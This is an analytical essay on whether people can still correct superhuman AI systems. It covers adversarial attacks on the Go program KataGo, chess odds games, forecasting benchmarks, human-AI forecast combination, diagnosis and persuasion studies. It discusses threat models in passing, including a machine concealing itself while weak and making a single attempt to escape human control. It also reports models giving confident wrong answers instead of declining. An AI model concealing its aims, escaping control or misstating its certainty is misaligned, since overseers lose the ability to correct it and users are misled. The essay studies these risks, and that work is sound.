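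Later evidence is thinner. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. He said they play confusing moves that the program follows until it collapses, and can win even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. This matches what Pelrine did, but Ke's remark does not establish how often the method works against the latest networks.

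### Does a flaw found by machine count?

People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, one reader objected that humans had not really beaten KataGo, because they had carried out a strategy that another program found with a substantial fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.

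The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If a computer found a refutation of Carlsen's favourite opening and a human memorised it and won, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The author also argued that a player can't memorise a reply to every possible position, so the computer has to supply something short and general enough to apply to new positions, which we would call an insight if it came from a human coach.

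Under Yudkowsky's thesis, whether KataGo is efficient depends on the observer. Before the experiments, an unaided player might have corrected KataGo in a ring position that happened to arise, but apparently could not have named a strategy for producing one. Human civilisation could have found such a strategy at any time, because it includes people who train adversaries. After the experiments, Pelrine could name and use one alone. A program can thus lose its efficiency relative to a person without changing, because the person has learned something.

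The adversary had no private information either. Everything it learned came from KataGo's own network and games, which KataGo's developers could have used in the same way. The constructions in *Logical Induction* and related work protect an agent by running its possible critics inside it, but self-play includes only the critics that happen to arise in training. KataGo had about seven times as much computation as the adversary, but none of it had been used to search for that critic.

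Unlimited games against a fixed copy of KataGo helped the attackers a great deal. An agent that kept its network secret would be harder to attack this way, but secrecy would not protect it completely. Without any retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

### Fortresses in chess

Chess programs misjudge fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. People found this mistake without training an adversary. In the example in *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can move the king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the 50-move rule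 applies. This rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The neural-network program Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions.

The error has a predictable direction, because Stockfish overrates the chances of the side with more pieces. Once the fortress is in place, every sensible move draws, so the wrong evaluation doesn't change the result. The error matters earlier, when Stockfish has to choose between a line that wins and one that lets the opponent build a fortress. A human who recognises the fortress can then recommend a better move.

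A commenter on the post explains why the developers have mostly left the flaw alone. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a test in which the new version plays many games against the old one. Fortresses are rare, and code that detects them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks someone could fairly easily build a version that handled these positions but was slightly weaker overall, and mentions some recent progress. The developers are maximising average results, which leaves some errors that people can see.

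Results from correspondence chess don't show whether a human adviser can take advantage of such errors. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use chess programs, called engines. Leading players now draw most of their games. This could be because both players recognise the same fortress and their contributions cancel out, or because neither contributes anything and their engines, with days to calculate, seldom make a mistake large enough to lose. A better test would have a human with an engine play against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Without results of that kind, Arbital's claim that human advice stopped helping around 2016 remains unproven, though any remaining benefit in ordinary games is probably small.

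### Average strength and worst-case strength

A strategy's exploitability is how much better an opponent can do against it than against perfect play. In the earlier route game, guarding route A every day has an exploitability of 13.3 percentage points, because the best reply succeeds 40% of the time instead of 26.7%. An agent that guards A every day and has only met humans who always take A would have a perfect record despite this weakness.

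Wang and colleagues note that nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, because that would require finding the best reply. Training an adversary gives only a lower limit, since the best reply must do at least as well as the adversary. When an attack fails, a better one may still exist. For example, one adversary won none of its 50 games, but won 47% after further training.

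In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's self-play did not. Both Go teams suggest trying methods that aim directly at such a strategy. One such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, has produced programs that beat professional poker players, and a related approach works in the board game Stratego, which has far more possible games than Go.

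Low exploitability and efficiency are different properties. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option with probability one third has an exploitability of zero. Against an opponent who always plays rock, that player wins only a third of the rounds on average, while a child watching could recommend paper, which would win every round. The player is therefore inefficient relative to the child. A program can also be exploitable but efficient relative to humans, if it has a serious weakness that no human can find.

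Games with hidden information make it harder to tell whether a program has made a mistake. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. Obscuro then played 117 games against people of varying skill. Excluding 17 games for reasons such as lost connections and deliberate losses, it won 97 and lost three. It next played a 20-game match against the top human player, and its developers concluded that it was superhuman.

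The three losses may not have been errors that anyone could have identified in advance. A player who moves a queen to a square that is probably safe will sometimes lose it to a hidden bishop, just as the agent guarding a route sometimes guards the wrong one. The 97 wins also don't rule out a weakness like KataGo's, since KataGo had an even more impressive record against people before anyone trained an adversary against it.

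### Playing without a queen

A game program's mistakes may matter little if it can still win from a much worse position. Chess players test this with odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 blog post by titotal, describes a series of handicap games against Stockfish. As an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, titotal had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of beating Stockfish 14 in an ordinary game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won almost all of them, and titotal needed about 50 games to get a first win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

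titotal won by exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and gave Stockfish far fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because it stays in the corner for much of the game, so the opening is effectively played on equal terms.

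Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, used a similar approach against KataGo in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he began the second with a long standard sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He avoided complicated fighting in the third game too, and won by 11.5 points.

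凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game. Such figures normally come from programs, and estimate each side's chance of winning if two equally strong programs played on. 99% was clearly too high as a forecast for a human playing KataGo. KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap, and most experts had thought before the match that even one win would be a good result for Shin.

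羊城晚报 also observed that when a program starts a fight or ignores a threatened group, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same attitude towards Carlsen, and it is sensible in most positions. But KataGo also ignored threats to its rings, and it had no answer to them. Players who defer to a stronger program will dismiss its real blunders along with moves that only look like blunders, which may be part of the reason the flaw went unnoticed for so long.

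### Engines that allow for human mistakes

Programs designed for odds games do far better than Stockfish did against titotal. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down. Since then volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero that give much larger odds, and by December 2025 these had played over a million games on the website Lichess.

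Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports a match on 29 November 2025 in which 19 strong players competed for prize money. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at the speed of blitz games, which last a few minutes, and played up to 12 opponents at once on a single graphics card. In the 31 games that it started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its score of 71% corresponds to a rating of 2321, which is master strength. No human won one of these games with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 92%.

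Shorter games favour the program even more. At rook odds in blitz, mostly with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. At queen odds, titotal had beaten Stockfish nine times out of ten, but a human now needs to be almost an international master, the title below grandmaster, to score half the points against Leela in blitz. The shorter time limit explains some of this difference. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, moving from classical to blitz games at rook odds lowers strong humans' performance by about 600 rating points.

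Most of the rest probably comes from how the programs model their opponents. Stockfish chooses moves by assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly. This works well in an even game, but a program that is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever it does. Suppose it can choose between two moves. The first holds out for 60 moves against perfect play, but every reply the human needs is obvious. The second loses in 20, but the human has to find three difficult replies and has a 70% chance of finding each, so they will find all three only about 34% of the time (0.7³). The second move is much better against this opponent, but a program that assumes perfect replies may choose the first because it delays defeat.

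The odds versions of Leela mostly use networks trained for positions with missing pieces and a search setting that allows for an imperfect opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela kept the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. titotal had guessed that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in an odds game by setting traps that a particular opponent would find difficult. If so, Stockfish was inefficient in those games, because a weaker player could have given it useful advice.

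Leela's model of its opponents also has a predictable error. It treats them as strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so Leela readily accepts a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players in Jerusalem took these draws, while stronger ones played on. As a result, Leela performed better against the titled players, at a level of 2417, than against the whole field. An onlooker who knew that Leela was facing a 1900-rated teenager could have advised it to avoid the repetition.

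Poker programs also have to choose between playing safely and exploiting mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learns to do both. It trains against strong versions of itself, its own older versions, and deliberately flawed players that imitate common human styles. It can also use earlier hands to judge its current opponent. Training against strong versions is meant to keep it from becoming easy to exploit while it learns to exploit others. A player who departs from safe play because an opponent seems weak will lose money if that opponent was only pretending, much as KataGo lost to moves that looked incompetent.

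The size of the remaining human advantage depends on practice as well as talent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. After about 300 games, Leela had scored over 86% against grandmasters and international masters, so Kaufman added a second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, eventually won by 20 points to 14. He had lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped. In March 2026 Kaufman announced a second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, and predicted that it would again take a player of about Xiong's level to win.

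### From the chessboard to real conflicts

titotal offered the games against Stockfish as an argument about AI. People sometimes say that a much more intelligent machine would win any conflict, as a grandmaster beats an amateur, so that the details don't matter. But the amateur wins with an extra queen, and humans might have a far larger advantage than that over a machine they discovered early. The Leela results weaken the example without overturning the principle. They show that the necessary advantage depends on how well the stronger side understands the weaker one's mistakes, and that a test against a program with no such understanding can greatly underestimate it.

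Several differences between chess and the real world favour the more intelligent side. titotal lists secret information, a much wider choice of strategies, new technology and the chance to persuade people to change sides. A chess player can regain a missing queen only by getting a pawn across the board, whereas a company or an army can start small and acquire resources. The human in an odds game also knows from the first move that there is an opponent. A commenter on titotal's post argues that a dangerous machine would not reveal itself while it was weak, so discovering it early would itself be a contest of intelligence. Another reader points out that strategy video games often give the computer large extra resources at the highest difficulty, and good human players still win.

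Other differences favour humans. A machine might depend on people for its electricity and hardware, and titotal remarks that intelligence is little help against a missile heading for the server farm. Humans could also use a less capable machine that they controlled. The rules of the odds matches forbid such help, so the matches measure what unaided people can do, not what human civilisation can do. An amateur with an extra rook and Stockfish on a phone would beat Leela almost every time.

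Practice could help either side. Leela's developers can adjust its settings after seeing how people respond in hundreds of thousands of games, while a machine planning a single attempt to escape human control would have no comparable practice. But Shin lost his first game and Xiong his first day before they learned how to win, and people facing such an attempt might not be able to try again after losing.

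## Can humans still correct AI forecasts?

Forecasting tests epistemic efficiency on real events. An AI system and people each give a probability for an event, and the outcome shows whose was closer. The questions cover elections, wars, prices and epidemics, so the results are more relevant than those from chess or Go to an agent that has to plan in the real world. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Epistemic efficiency requires more than equal accuracy, because when two equally accurate forecasters disagree, combining their forecasts improves on both.

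### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases questions in rounds of 500. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet or forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants may search the web and combine several AI models. The top system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, looks up recent news, collects forecasts from a group of models and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a final forecast.

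The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that they forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems entered in 2026 answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecast, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the price implies a 70% chance, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.2² = 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05.

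In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

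A high p-value can't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can also produce one when their skill differs. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

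Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected a week later that AI systems were improving every month while the human baseline had not been updated since 2024. The superforecasters had also hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams forecast better than individuals. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered with little more than a sports database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the human baseline does date from 2024. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

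### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a comparison called *FutureEval* that avoids much of this problem. It has three parts: a ranking of AI models that all use the same prompt, tournaments for forecasting bots that outside developers build, and a human baseline. For the baseline, Metaculus picks ten Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy and clearly explained reasoning. Each season, these forecasters answer a random selection of the bots' questions, so both groups forecast the same events at nearly the same time.

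In the spring of 2026, Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing what the Pros had said. To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranked all the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten, which avoids picking bots that merely got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

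The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the Pros give it 60% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6) = −18.2.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
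| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the last result with a p-value of 0.935, from which the interval in the table is derived. The Pros were ahead in every season, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. In the individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

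In the spring results, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions but came out only slightly ahead on average, because the bots won by larger margins. This can happen when one side is a little more confident. For example, if the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90%, the Pros score 5.4 points more than the bots when the event happens and 69.3 points less when it doesn't. If such events happen 93% of the time, the two sides tie on average even though the Pros win on 93% of the questions. Counting wins is therefore a poor test of whether people can correct an AI.

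Adding more bots to a team did not improve its score. In the summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A plain median gives weak and strong bots equal weight.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, lets people and bots compete as individuals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer contest still running, a bot was in first place and AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. Luck can affect the rankings a lot in a contest of about 50 questions, so the order of the leaders is weak evidence of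 who forecasts best.

### Why a tie leaves room for correction

Suppose a person and an AI both have a Brier score of 0.16, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging any two forecasts gives a Brier score equal to the mean of their scores minus a quarter of their mean squared difference:

0.16 − 0.2²/4 = 0.15.

When two forecasters are equally accurate but sometimes disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either one's, because averaging cancels part of each one's errors. Anyone who sees both a person's forecasts and an AI's can therefore improve on the AI's, even when the person is only as accurate as the AI.

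If an AI passes the residual test, its errors are unrelated to anything the person can work out from shared evidence, including the difference between their forecasts. By the same arithmetic, the person's Brier score must then be worse than the AI's by exactly the mean squared difference between the forecasts. In the example, if the AI is efficient and scores 0.16, the person must score 0.20. Equal scores are therefore evidence against efficiency, unless the person has private information or always makes the same forecasts as the AI.

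Logarithmic scores work similarly. On the summer 2026 questions, averaging the Pros' and bots' forecasts would have beaten the bot team by at least 0.13 points per question, which is half the Pros' lead. The gain would have been larger the more the teams disagreed, but the minimum is guaranteed only for those questions. If the Pros were lucky that season, their luck would also have raised the average's score, and that might not happen again. A proper test has to set the weights using past questions and apply them to new ones.

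Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out the best weights. They consider an existing forecast g and a second forecast f. Let e = g − y be the first forecast's error, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let d = f − g be the disagreement. The best mixture moves a fraction λ of the way from g towards f:

λ = −E[de]/E[d²], which lowers the Brier score by E[de]²/E[d²].

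Suppose an AI's forecast g has a Brier score of 0.15, a person's forecast f has a score of 0.18, and the mean squared difference between the forecasts is 0.05. Then E[de] = (0.18 − 0.15 − 0.05)/2 = −0.01, so the best λ is 0.2. Moving the AI's forecast a fifth of the way towards the person's lowers its score from 0.15 to 0.148, even though the person is the worse forecaster. If the person's score were 0.20, with the other numbers unchanged, their forecast would add nothing. Above 0.20, the best λ is negative, so moving the AI's forecast away from the person's would improve it.

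### Replacing the AI's forecast with the market price

The simplest way to correct an AI's forecast is to replace it with the market price. This would improve most entries on ForecastBench. Dominus examined 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and tested the 527 entries with enough forecasts. The author is anonymous, but the data and code are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

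After correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries scored worse than the market price and none clearly beat it. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would be expected by luck to pass an uncorrected test for beating the market, and two did. These were one of Cassi's systems, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017).

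Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out weeks before. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled it out because it was leading on market questions, so its good score can't also count as an independent check.

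Dominus describes the losing entries as worse than the price they were shown, which is slightly too harsh. Entrants see a price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due, but their forecasts are scored against the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so some of the 442 may have been as accurate as the price entrants saw. By a rougher count that uses the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying that price would have.

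ForecastBench's baseline models forecast much better when they are given the market price. The benchmark's operators ran them on the same questions with and without it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made it less accurate.

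Good Judgment had raised a related worry about an older model, GPT-4.5. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so its score reflected the market's skill more than its own. Copying doesn't make an agent less efficient, because an estimate copied from a good price is as hard to correct as the price itself. But an agent that only copies can't forecast better than the people who set the price, and it has nothing to copy where no market exists.

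Good Judgment also summarises a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written explanations mentioned relying heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters reportedly did better. In September 2025 they correctly forecast a rate cut with 100% probability, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. This is limited evidence, because the Fed makes only eight such decisions a year and a 100% forecast gets the best possible score if the event happens and the worst if it doesn't.

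Market prices do not always improve on forecasts from expert models. Prediction markets on US flu hospitalisations opened in January 2026, and *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared them with FluSight, a combination of expert models. FluSight was more accurate on every measure. The researchers then searched for the mixture of the two that would have scored best, and found that adding the market to FluSight did not improve the score.

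Some forecasting startups claim to make trading profits with their AI systems. The companies are describing their own products, and a profitable period can come from luck or from a strategy, such as selling options, that can make steady profits until a rare, large loss. A complete record of trades would be better evidence. Even that would show only that the AI could correct the market, and people or markets might still be able to correct the AI.

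### Mixing human and AI forecasts

The most direct evidence that people can still improve an AI's forecasts comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI system that was statistically level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy markets, the system's Brier score was 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A mixture of the two beat both, so each contained information that the other lacked, and neither was efficient relative to the other.

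Earlier studies found the same pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues showed language models the median human forecast, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. In 2025 Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of two to 16 members and found that mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of either alone. The models were more accurate individually, but people's answers varied more, so their errors cancelled out better.

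Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse, adding AI forecasts to human and statistical ones. They used 4,974 resolved questions and four freely available language models without web search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came mostly from markets and forecasting crowds. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The method set the weights using only questions that had already been resolved when each forecast was made.

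The gain depended on how many people had already worked on a question. The models received an average weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. So only busy markets were close to efficient relative to these weak models. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved what they added, probably because they relied on it.

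This result has two weaknesses. The models made their forecasts after the events had happened. The researchers chose questions from after each model's training data ended, but they could not rule out that some answers had leaked to the models. There was also a gain on a later set of 1,173 questions, but the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

Some studies found that human predictions did not improve AI forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a contest to predict how well new ventures would do, adding the best human's predictions to the best model's did not improve them, and neither did any other human-AI pair the researchers examined. The AI may have been efficient relative to these experts on that task. However, the researchers only averaged finished predictions. Experts who could read the model's reasoning might have spotted mistakes that averaging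 can't fix.

Byun and Wilder (2026) explain in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* why combining human and AI forecasts can fail to improve them. When people don't know how reliable an AI is, as is often the case on a new kind of question, they can be sure of gaining from it if its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from theirs. If both tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be accurate enough, or the people inaccurate enough, to make up for it. On ForecastBench questions, the errors of humans and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96, and combining their forecasts brought almost no gain.

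That figure may be unreliable, because the human forecasts in the data had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. Skilled forecasters don't do that badly, so the forecasts may have been matched to outcomes incorrectly, which would push the human and AI errors in the same direction. In the second dataset, on the results of social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and mixing reduced the error of the human predictions by about 3%.

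The most important test at the end of 2026 would combine the Pros' forecasts with those of the top bots, using weights fixed in advance, but nobody seems to have published it. The successful combinations used older or weaker systems, and they show that AI forecasters were inefficient relative to people and markets in 2024 and 2025. For the newest systems, the best evidence is their near-tie with the Pros, which suggests that the Pros can still add something.

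### Errors with a known direction

People can correct an AI's forecasts without making their own if they already know which way the AI tends to be wrong. This may be possible for forecasts of AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one.

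A single surprise proves little, since one in 20 events that forecasters put at 5% should happen. A run of surprises in the same direction would be stronger evidence of a problem, because anyone who knew the record could expect to improve the next forecast by raising it. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a real problem. If there is one, human superforecasters can't be relied on to fix it, because they make the same mistake as the AIs. Someone who had kept count of past errors could do better than the AIs or the superforecasters.

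Language models also tend to guess when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

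Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. For a second model with a rate of 4%, fewer than 3% of answers are wrong. A reader who treats every answer from the first model as certain will be overconfident, and the published rate makes this easy to foresee. The bias is partly the reader's, because the answers come without probabilities. If the model gave calibrated probabilities with its guesses, the guessing would do no harm. The difference between the models also shows that developers can reduce this guessing.

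### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Most forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a certain action, which is a conditional question. Around the autumn of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the systems didn't seem to fully understand the idea. The experts he consulted a year later expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

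People can find some errors in an AI's conditional forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI gives a recession a 30% chance overall, 40% if the government raises taxes and 35% if it doesn't. The overall probability has to lie between the two conditional ones, so at least one of the three is wrong. Someone who knows no economics could point out the inconsistency, but wouldn't know which number to change.

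A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a planner, just as share prices conditional on a chief executive's dismissal can mislead a board deciding whether to dismiss them. A recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but perhaps only because a weak economy makes both more likely. To find the effect of the election result, a forecaster has to hold the state of the economy and other causes fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI. At least one company already attempts something like this.

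Checking the results is harder, since nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and continue the game many times, then compare an AI's forecast of the decision's effects with the actual effects.

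## Can humans still find better actions than AI systems choose?

In the most direct test of an AI system's instrumental efficiency, a human with the same information would amend the system's plans for many similar tasks. Researchers would then use the original plans for half of the tasks and the amended plans for the other half, and compare how well each served the system's goal. In practice, researchers rarely run this test. They usually compare AI systems working alone with people working alone, which shows who does better on average but not whether the people could have corrected the AI. By late 2026, AI systems were outperforming people in such comparisons in fields including medicine and fundraising, but researchers at OpenAI still often had to step in when their own agents worked on longer tasks.

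### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

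The physicians worked alone with reference materials. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and neither took part in the comparison. The study therefore compares the system with a much weaker observer than a good hospital, let alone human civilisation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation assessed which evidence the system asked for and what its tests would cost, but did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

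A gap of 47 percentage points isn't enough to tell us whether the physicians could correct the system. In 100 of the difficult cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. A physician who is right in 36 cases might be right in all of those 17 or in none. If the physician's successes are unrelated to the AI's, the physician will be right in about six of the 17 (0.36 × 17), but wrong in about 53 of the 83 that the AI gets right (0.64 × 83). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about nine times out of ten. The physician can improve on the AI's choices only if something distinguishes the six cases from the 53.

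### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

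| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasive effect of each of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies. After allowing for chance, they found nobody more persuasive than the AI.

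In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

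However, the researchers chose the AI's strategy for it. They told it to persuade by supplying information, which earlier research had found to work best, and in the fundraising experiment they told it to explain what donations achieve. The results therefore don't show that the AI would have picked the best strategy by itself.

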